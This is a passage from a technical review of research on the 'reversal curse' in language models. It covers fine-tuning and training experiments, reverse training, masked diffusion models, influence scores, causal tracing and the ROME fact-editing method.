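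Fine-tuning also tests some of the effects that the influence calculation left out. The published scores covered only MLP weights, treated layers as independent and assumed that effects were linear. When Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model, they updated all its weights over many steps, so transfer through attention, embeddings or interactions between layers could have appeared. Reverse recall was still no better than guessing. This makes it much less likely that the approximations alone explain the low influence scores.

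Fine-tuning is a poor approximation of pretraining, where a model learns a fact among billions of other passages while it is still learning the language.

### Models trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the whole corpus themselves. It consisted of biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. Every biography began with the person's name. They trained models from scratch on this text and then asked them reverse questions, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain city.

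The models also trained on reverse questions and answers for half of the people, which gave them 50,000 examples of going from details to a name. Accuracy on reverse questions about the other half was still close to zero. Allen-Zhu and Li report that this held regardless of training method, data or model size, unless the text itself gave the details before the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the order of details within a biography. If biographies always named the employer before its city, a model could give a person's employer and then the city, but struggled to give the city and then the employer. When the researchers shuffled the sentences, the model could do both almost perfectly. The people and the facts were the same in both cases, so this clearly shows that the order of the text matters.

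In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, GPT-2-style models learned from paragraphs about invented families. The test families' relationships appeared in only one order, such as "A is the father of B", while facts about jobs appeared in both ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"). The models recalled family relationships far worse in reverse, but recalled jobs nearly equally well in both directions.

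This comparison is harder to interpret because names and jobs differ in more than word order, with 300 real occupations and up to a million possible names. A better test would have put some of the family relationships in both orders. Most of the results also come from single runs.

The study also found that the models could connect a relation to its inverse. In the best settings, a model that had read only "A is the father of B" could name A's son more than 95% of the time. That question uses a relation word the model had never seen with this pair, but it still gives A and asks for B. The models mostly couldn't name A when given B, but a failure to connect inverse relations can't be the main reason for this reversal curse here, since they could connect "father" to "son".

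Experiments of this kind can also test whether habits of phrasing cause order-specific learning. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a next-token model from scratch on a small world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data included all 40,000 possible statements except 200, which were the reverses of the test facts. The model's accuracy on those 200 was near 0%, and a preference for one order in the training data can't explain this, because the two orders were almost equally common.

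It remains puzzling that Wang and Sun's next-token models did learn to reverse facts from a similar mixture.

### Training on reversed text

Writing every fact in both orders is impractical for a real corpus. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction and added a reversed copy of each training text. They tried reversing the order of all the words, reversing the word order while keeping names intact, and splitting the text into random chunks and reversing their order.

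In their simplest test, the training data gave every pair of invented entities in one order and half of the pairs in the other order too. A model trained normally scored 0% on the missing half. Adding reversed text with names kept intact raised this to 100%. Reversing the text word by word also reversed the names, so the model still had to put each name's words back in order. This method worked for two-word names (95.8%) but not for five-word names (2.0%).

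The same thing happened with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Given all six details about a person, a model trained on reversed text with names kept intact produced the full name 99.0% of the time, but the last name only 0.3% of the time. A model trained on text reversed word by word produced the last name 99.3% of the time and never produced the full name. Each model could start only with the part of the name that had come first in its reversed text.

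Neither version could identify a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all six details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. A birth date alone is a poor match for that context, and the context factor in an influence score would be low for the same reason.

Golovneva and colleagues think of backwards English as a second language. The model learns a fact in that language and then uses it in ordinary English. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues found that influence carries over from English to Korean and Turkish in large models. In both cases the language changes, but the cue still comes before the answer.

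Golovneva and colleagues also tried the method in real pretraining, with 1.4-billion-parameter models. One model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of normal text. Others were trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, which took the same amount of computation. When given the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the normally trained model was right 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the best reverse-trained model. With ten attempts, the figures were 3.9% and 10.4%.

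This is some evidence that the direction of text matters in pretraining, but it doesn't show that reverse training closed a gap between the two directions, because the ordinary model hardly had one. With ten attempts, that model also scored 3.9% in the other direction. A model this small seems to know very few of these facts, and a celebrity's name is probably easier to guess than a parent's.

The results for invented celebrities are much clearer. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on name-first facts, and its reverse accuracy rose from 0% with ordinary training to 99.0% with random chunks. For description-first facts, it rose from 4.0% to 70.0%. Both training methods used next-token prediction and the same facts.

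### Changing what the model has to predict

The opposite experiment keeps the text the same and changes the training task. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GLM, a family of language models, on Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts. They used both of GLM's training tasks: next-token prediction and blank infilling, in which the model fills in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides.

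They also devised a method called BICO for Llama models, which normally use only the words to the left when predicting a token. During training, BICO hides 15% of the tokens and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. About half of the training steps still use next-token prediction, and the trained model generates text in the normal way.

| Model | Training task | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
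|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

Reverse accuracy can exceed same-order accuracy because the reverse answer is a short name.

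For each model, the facts and their wording were identical under both tasks. If one-way recall depended only on how often the text puts A before B, changing the task should have made no difference. The literal version of the corpus-direction explanation is therefore wrong. The more charitable version and the directional-recall explanation both remain possible, because both predict that the gap will close.

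Blank infilling changes two things at once. The model gets the words on both sides of each gap, and it has to predict the name (A) from the description (B). Coda-Forno and colleagues separated these by hiding words anywhere except in A, the answer to the reverse question. The model still had the words on both sides of each gap, but it never had to fill in A. Reverse accuracy on a set of invented celebrities fell from 86.4% with ordinary masking to 0%, and it also fell to 0% on two other datasets. Context on both sides is therefore not enough, and the model must also be trained to predict A from B.

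Even that practice doesn't always work. When Lv and colleagues trained Llama on facts stated with the description first, BICO made the correct description more probable after the name but hardly improved exact answers. They suggest that a model gives some probability to many possible descriptions after a name, which would make it less likely to produce the right one. This explanation seems plausible. The result also shows why partial transfer is easier to detect from probabilities than from exact answers.

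### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are language models trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens. They generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several steps. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with three next-token models after fine-tuning on facts in one direction. On relations from T-REx, LLaDA scored 92.3% in the trained direction and 81.5% in reverse. The next-token models scored at least 87% in the trained direction and less than 3% in reverse.

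The contrast was smaller for facts about parents and children. After training from parent to child, LLaDA scored 48.3% in reverse, and the next-token model Llama 3.1 scored 15.9%. Some of that 15.9% may come from pretraining, because the people are real and the reverse question asks for the parent of a more famous child, which is the direction models tend to know already. When the directions were swapped, Llama 3.1 scored only 6.9%.

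LLaDA and Llama also differ in their pretraining, so the paper's one-layer experiments are a better test of the training task's effect. The training sequences always put a lowercase letter before its uppercase partner. In the test, the uppercase letter came first and the models had to predict the lowercase one. A masked model got between 34% and 56% right, depending on sequence length, while a next-token model got none right.

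The paper argues that masking alone doesn't explain this. Training on "[blank] is B" teaches the model to predict A when B is on the right, but the reverse question puts B on the left. In a one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is

$$\alpha \, Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A, and $\alpha$ is the attention that the blank pays to B. With the position methods used in most current models, $Y_{A,B}$ doesn't depend on where B is. Training with B on the right therefore strengthens a number that the model can use again when B is on the left, as long as the blank still pays attention to B. Next-token training on "A is B" strengthens $Y_{B,A}$ and leaves $Y_{A,B}$ unchanged.

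A good test of this account is to change only how the one-layer model encodes position. With ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% for a method that mixes position into the stored information and 43.1% for RoPE, a method common in large language models. It was 99.8% for ALiBi, which leaves the content part of the attention score unchanged by position. Accuracy in the trained direction was at least 98% for all three. The text and the training task were the same, so whether a fact transfers also depends on the architecture.

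Masking doesn't guarantee transfer either. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on 1,513 parent-child pairs and then taught it to answer questions about them. It answered 92.0% of questions in the trained wording ("Who is A's parent?"), but only 46.7% when asked "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% when asked "Whose parent is B?"

He and colleagues take this to mean that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. But "Whose child is A?" keeps the original direction and scored only 24.5%, so much of the drop may be due to the new wording. New wording is less likely to explain their results for companies and chief executives, where a reworded question in the trained direction scored 77.8% and both reverse questions scored below 1%.

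The second stage of training may be partly to blame. It hid only the answer, so the model was trained to predict B from A but never A from B. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments, removing the training on predicting A was enough to eliminate reverse recall. However, the first stage in the experiments by He and colleagues did include that training, and they blame an imbalance in the company data instead.

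### Transfer that an influence score could miss

For masked models, a local estimate gets the direction of the effect right. If a small training step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss on the forward fact, the loss on the reverse question changes by about

$$-\eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}$$

This product of gradients is an influence score without the correction for curvature. In *A Theoretical Analysis*, the two gradients pointed in broadly similar directions throughout LLaDA's fine-tuning on parent-child facts, and the probability of the reverse answer rose steadily. So gradient-based estimates can detect transfer between orders, at least in this kind of model.

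The clearest cases of transfer in next-token models involve unusual training data. Wang and Sun did not compute influence scores for their models, and Ma and colleagues' Identity Bridge method suggests that such scores can miss part of what a fact taught in the forward order contributes.

Lv and colleagues' translation test might be another case of transfer across word order. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 100 phrases translated from Chinese to English, then tested the same phrases from English to Chinese. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. The gain could equally come from practice with the question format, or from a general boost to the Chinese phrases like the one "Zorald Pfaff" got from appearing on its own. Training on the same phrases with the wrong translations would show how much of the gain depends on the pairing.

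## Inside the model: evidence for one-way lookup

Training experiments show that next-token models rarely learn a fact in reverse, but not how they recall the facts they have learned. According to the directional-recall explanation, a model has one entry for getting from A to B and would need another for getting from B to A. Researchers have looked for such entries by tracing how models recall facts and by rewriting single facts in their weights.

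### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea of a lookup comes from the structure of the MLP. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer turns the vector $x$ at a token position into

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the input and $k_i$ measures how well they match, and the function $f$ typically turns negative dot products into zero or nearly zero. The neuron then adds $v_i$, scaled by the result of $f$, to the output.

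Suppose one neuron's key matches "Tom Cruise" and its value makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. His name activates the neuron, but "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" doesn't, because the layer compares its input only with keys. Running the lookup backwards would require comparing the input with the values and adding up the keys, which a transformer never does.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether neurons in a trained model behave like this. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one repeated pattern for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows.

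The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a value most favoured matched the next word of the key's top training example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron.

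Geva and colleagues observed that keys in feed-forward layers respond to recognisable patterns and that some values predict the next token, but they did not find a neuron for each fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as only one interpretation of these layers.

### How a model might look up Tom Cruise's mother

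Nanda's thread sketches how a transformer could complete a sentence about Tom Cruise with his mother's name:

1. At the token "Cruise", an early attention head brings in the information that the previous token was "Tom".
2. An MLP neuron activates only when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom".
3. The neuron's output includes separate signals for "Mary" as the next word, "Lee" as the one after that, and "Pfeiffer" as the third.
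4. The signal for "Mary" feeds directly into the model's prediction, while later attention heads carry the other two to the positions where the model needs them.

To answer the reverse question, the model would need a neuron that activates on "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and promotes "Tom". This neuron would have a different key and value, so strengthening the first neuron would not strengthen it.

Nanda presents the sketch as an intuition about how the lookup could work. It leaves out the relation being asked about, since the neuron activates at "Cruise", before the model has read whether the question is about his mother or his latest film.

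Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, propose an account that fills this gap. When a model reads the last token of a subject's name, the middle MLP layers retrieve many facts about the subject, and attention in later layers carries the information to the end of the prompt. Their evidence comes from causal tracing. They first ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its original value.

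Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only an MLP layer's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. This shows that the MLP layers matter when the model processes the subject, but every prompt named the subject and left the model to supply the object. Causal tracing on reverse prompts could show whether recall in that direction uses the same layers.

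### Editing a fact in one direction

Meng and colleagues also developed a method for rewriting a single fact, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of one MLP layer as a store of key-value pairs. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key $k_*$ from the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

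$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Here $C$ records how the layer's inputs usually vary, and $\Lambda$ is the required change in output, suitably scaled. For another input $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)$$

The term in brackets has the same form as the context factor in an influence score. It is large when the new input resembles the subject's name and small when it doesn't. The change will therefore have little effect on a prompt that mentions only Paris, unless the model represents "Paris" and "Space Needle" similarly.

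The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* reports the effects of editing facts in language models, mostly GPT-2. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote as if the tower were there, but only if the prompt named the tower. Given a prompt about Rome, it wrote about the Colosseum, and given one about Paris, it still wrote about the Eiffel Tower.

The Paris result is more informative than most experiments with invented facts because GPT-2's pretraining data almost certainly stated this fact in both orders. If both directions had used one shared record, and ROME had changed that record, the Paris prompt should have stopped producing the Eiffel Tower. But ROME might have added a stronger signal for "Rome" without changing the original record, and then the prompt would still have produced the tower even with a shared record. The result also rests on a few hand-picked examples.

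Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested nine editing methods on a much larger set of facts. One edit was meant to teach the model that Paris is the capital of England. They asked the model which country Paris is the capital of (the forward question) and what the capital of England is (the reverse question). They also asked a yes-or-no version, "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" The table shows results for four methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

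| Editing method | Forward question | Reworded forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 90.0% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 91.4% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 93.5% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The other three methods change the weights, and their edits survived rewording but not reversal. A lookup keyed to a name should produce this pattern, because a reworded question still contains the name. Calderon and colleagues found something similar for facts that models learned in ordinary training. In 104 comparisons, it made no significant difference whether questions followed the source article's wording or used a more natural one.

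However, the reverse questions were unusually hard. Xu and colleagues kept only edits for which the model could already give the original answer to the reverse question, so "Paris" had to become more likely than "London". An edit could have made "Paris" much more likely without overtaking "London", so they also measured probabilities. Most methods left the desired answer no more likely than before, or made it less likely, which competition from "London" can't explain.

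The yes-or-no results are better, perhaps because the question contains both names. A model can check whether "Paris" leads to "England" using only the new forward entry. Editing may also have made some models more prone to answering yes.

These results are weaker evidence about storage than they first appear. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to write an entry keyed to the subject, which partly explains why its edits fail in reverse. Fine-tuning has no such design, but its failure shows that what the model learns depends on the order in which a fact is stated, which is compatible with more than one way of storing facts.

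Some evidence also suggests that edits can work in both directions. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links success in the reverse direction to a bilinear structure inside the model, in which a matrix for each relation connects the vectors for two entities and its transpose can serve the inverse relation. One-way lookup may therefore be something models usually learn rather than an unavoidable limit of transformers.

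### Separate entries in models that answer both ways

A model that can answer in both directions is a better place to look for a shared record. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained such models on four sets of facts. The sets covered a small world of abstract entities and relations, comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, and nonsense words arranged in a hierarchy like that of dogs and mammals.

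The experiments compared ordinary next-token training with standard masked language modelling and a second masking method, which trained a next-token model to predict a complete fact after seeing a copy with some words hidden. Next-token training gave reverse accuracy near zero on all four datasets. Masked language modelling reached 100% on the abstract world and 60.2% on the nonsense creatures, while the second method reached 99.5% and 16.7%. On the celebrities, the second method reached 45.0%, about half the figure for masked language modelling.

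Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded the MLP activations at the point where each model had to answer. They compared the activations for "A leads to B" with those for the reverse fact, for other facts about the same entity, and for unrelated facts. With both kinds of masking, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the model trained by standard masking, they were about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts.

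To test whether a consistent step might still link the two directions, the researchers subtracted the activations for the reverse fact from those for the forward fact, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between other pairs of facts. The classifier couldn't distinguish reverse pairs from unrelated pairs in the next-token model trained with masking, and in the standard masked model it mostly couldn't distinguish them from pairs of facts about the same entity.

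Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret both results as signs of two separate entries, though they acknowledge that the classifier could have missed a nonlinear link. A more basic problem is that they measured activations at the answer position, where one set has to produce B and the other has to produce A. These activations should differ even if both answers came from a shared record. The distances were also averaged over only 20 facts.

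Another of their experiments is more convincing. They trained a masked model on facts of the form "A leads to B" but never hid B, so the model saw B in every example without having to predict it. When they then hid B, the model got 0% right, even though the fact and its order were the same as in training. Seeing a name in the input evidently doesn't teach a model to produce it. This supports Nanda's claim that recognising "Tom Cruise" and producing "Tom Cruise" depend on different weights.

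The best test would be to edit a fact in one direction in a model that can answer both ways and see whether the other direction changes. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that a masked diffusion model may be able in principle to answer a reverse question, yet an edit fitted to one cue may still have no effect when the question starts from the other. It proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement, which amounts to writing two entries.

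### Is the reverse fact missing or just hard to retrieve?

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might lack the reverse fact, or might have it but fail to retrieve it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned six chat models on a mixture of name-first and description-first facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, then asked open questions and four-option ones. The table shows the range across the six models. For open questions, the score is the percentage of the right answer's words that appeared in the response.

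| Order in training | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name to description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description to name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description to name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name to description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2% |

For facts stated name first, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they usually picked it from a list. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models do associate the name with the description, and that the reversal curse is mainly a problem with backward recall.

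The success is weak evidence for that conclusion because, as in Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice test, a model needs only the forward entry once the options include the name.

The description-first results are harder to reconcile with a shared record. On multiple-choice questions about these facts, the same models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Every question contained both the right name and the right description, so a model that could look up a shared record by either one should have done well regardless of which came first in training. The models failed even when asked to choose the name that matched a description, although they almost always gave the right name when no options were listed.

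Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, 70–100% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject, depending on the model and the type of question. In one example, the model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to match that description with a name, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. A measure of each word's effect on the answer through attention was also higher for names than for descriptions in the middle and later layers.

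If models start from names, a one-way lookup explains all the results in the table. Name-first sentences create the entries that this lookup needs, and description-first sentences create entries that the models don't use when there are names to choose from. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of three did not help. This explanation depends on the models' habit of starting from names, and Lin and colleagues say they have not established what causes it.

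### Reversing a fact in the prompt

The same models can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt. If a prompt contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" followed by the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", attention can match the name in the question to the earlier text and retrieve information from the sentence where it appeared. The model needs no stored entry linking the two names, and their order in the sentence doesn't matter because the model has processed both before it answers.

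So the model can understand the reversed question and produce the name "Tom Cruise", which rules out two simple explanations of the reversal curse. Transformers can evidently also link two names in both directions while processing a prompt. The difficulty must therefore lie in storing the fact in the weights or retrieving it, and both the corpus-direction and directional-recall explanations place it there.

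Having the fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee success, as IKE's 51.8% in the editing tests shows. In most of its failures, the model returned to the original answer, such as London, so a well-learned fact in the weights can evidently override one in the prompt.

Reasoning may help with reverse questions partly because it lets the model read a fact from its context instead of recalling it from its weights. Once a model has written "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in its reasoning, it can use that sentence in either direction. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. The model must still produce Tom Cruise's name first, which is easier if the question narrows down the candidates.

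### What influence scores add

An influence score estimates the effect of further training. Unlike causal tracing, it doesn't show which parts of the existing model matter when the model answers. A layer could be essential for recalling a fact and still get a low score, for example if the model already predicts the training text so well that the text produces almost no gradient.

This may be why the two kinds of evidence point to somewhat different layers. Meng and colleagues found that the middle layers mattered most when the model processed the subject, while Grosse and colleagues found that influence on simple factual completions was concentrated in the upper layers. Both findings can be true if the middle layers retrieve information about the subject and additional training mostly adjusts how the upper layers turn it into words. The studies also used different models, so the comparison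 is rough.

Scores for individual layers could help test whether models read names in lower layers and produce them in upper ones. Grosse and colleagues published such scores for many ordinary queries, but apparently not for flipped sequences. Their word-order results give only the total score for each sequence.

A total score near zero could hide effects that cancel across layers. Suppose the relation in a flipped sentence adds 0.02 in the middle layers and subtracts 0.02 elsewhere. The total would be zero, even though the middle layers had learned something that helps in both directions. One could check for this by subtracting the score for "Zorald Pfaff" alone from the score for the full flipped sentence, layer by layer. A difference close to zero in every layer would rule out this kind of transfer. It wouldn't prove that the split between lower and upper layers is the cause, since separate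 weights for reading and predicting within each layer could give the same result.

The flipped translations would be the most interesting case, because most of the influence on the English-to-Mandarin query came from the middle layers, the most likely place for a shared representation. If the small influence that remained after the flip were also concentrated in those layers, that would be some evidence of a partly shared record.

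Even these scores would cover only the MLP weights, which Grosse and colleagues chose partly because of Meng and colleagues' findings. The low scores for flipped text therefore can't confirm that the MLP layers are the right place to look. In Nanda's sketch, attention heads assemble the name at the start and deliver most of the answer at the end, and Meng and colleagues found that attention mattered most at the last token of the prompt. If training on text in one order changed these heads in a way that helped with the other order, the published scores would not show it. The fine-tuning experiments that updated every weight also found no transfer, which makes this less likely, but nobody seems to have computed influence scores for the attention heads on the flipped sentences.
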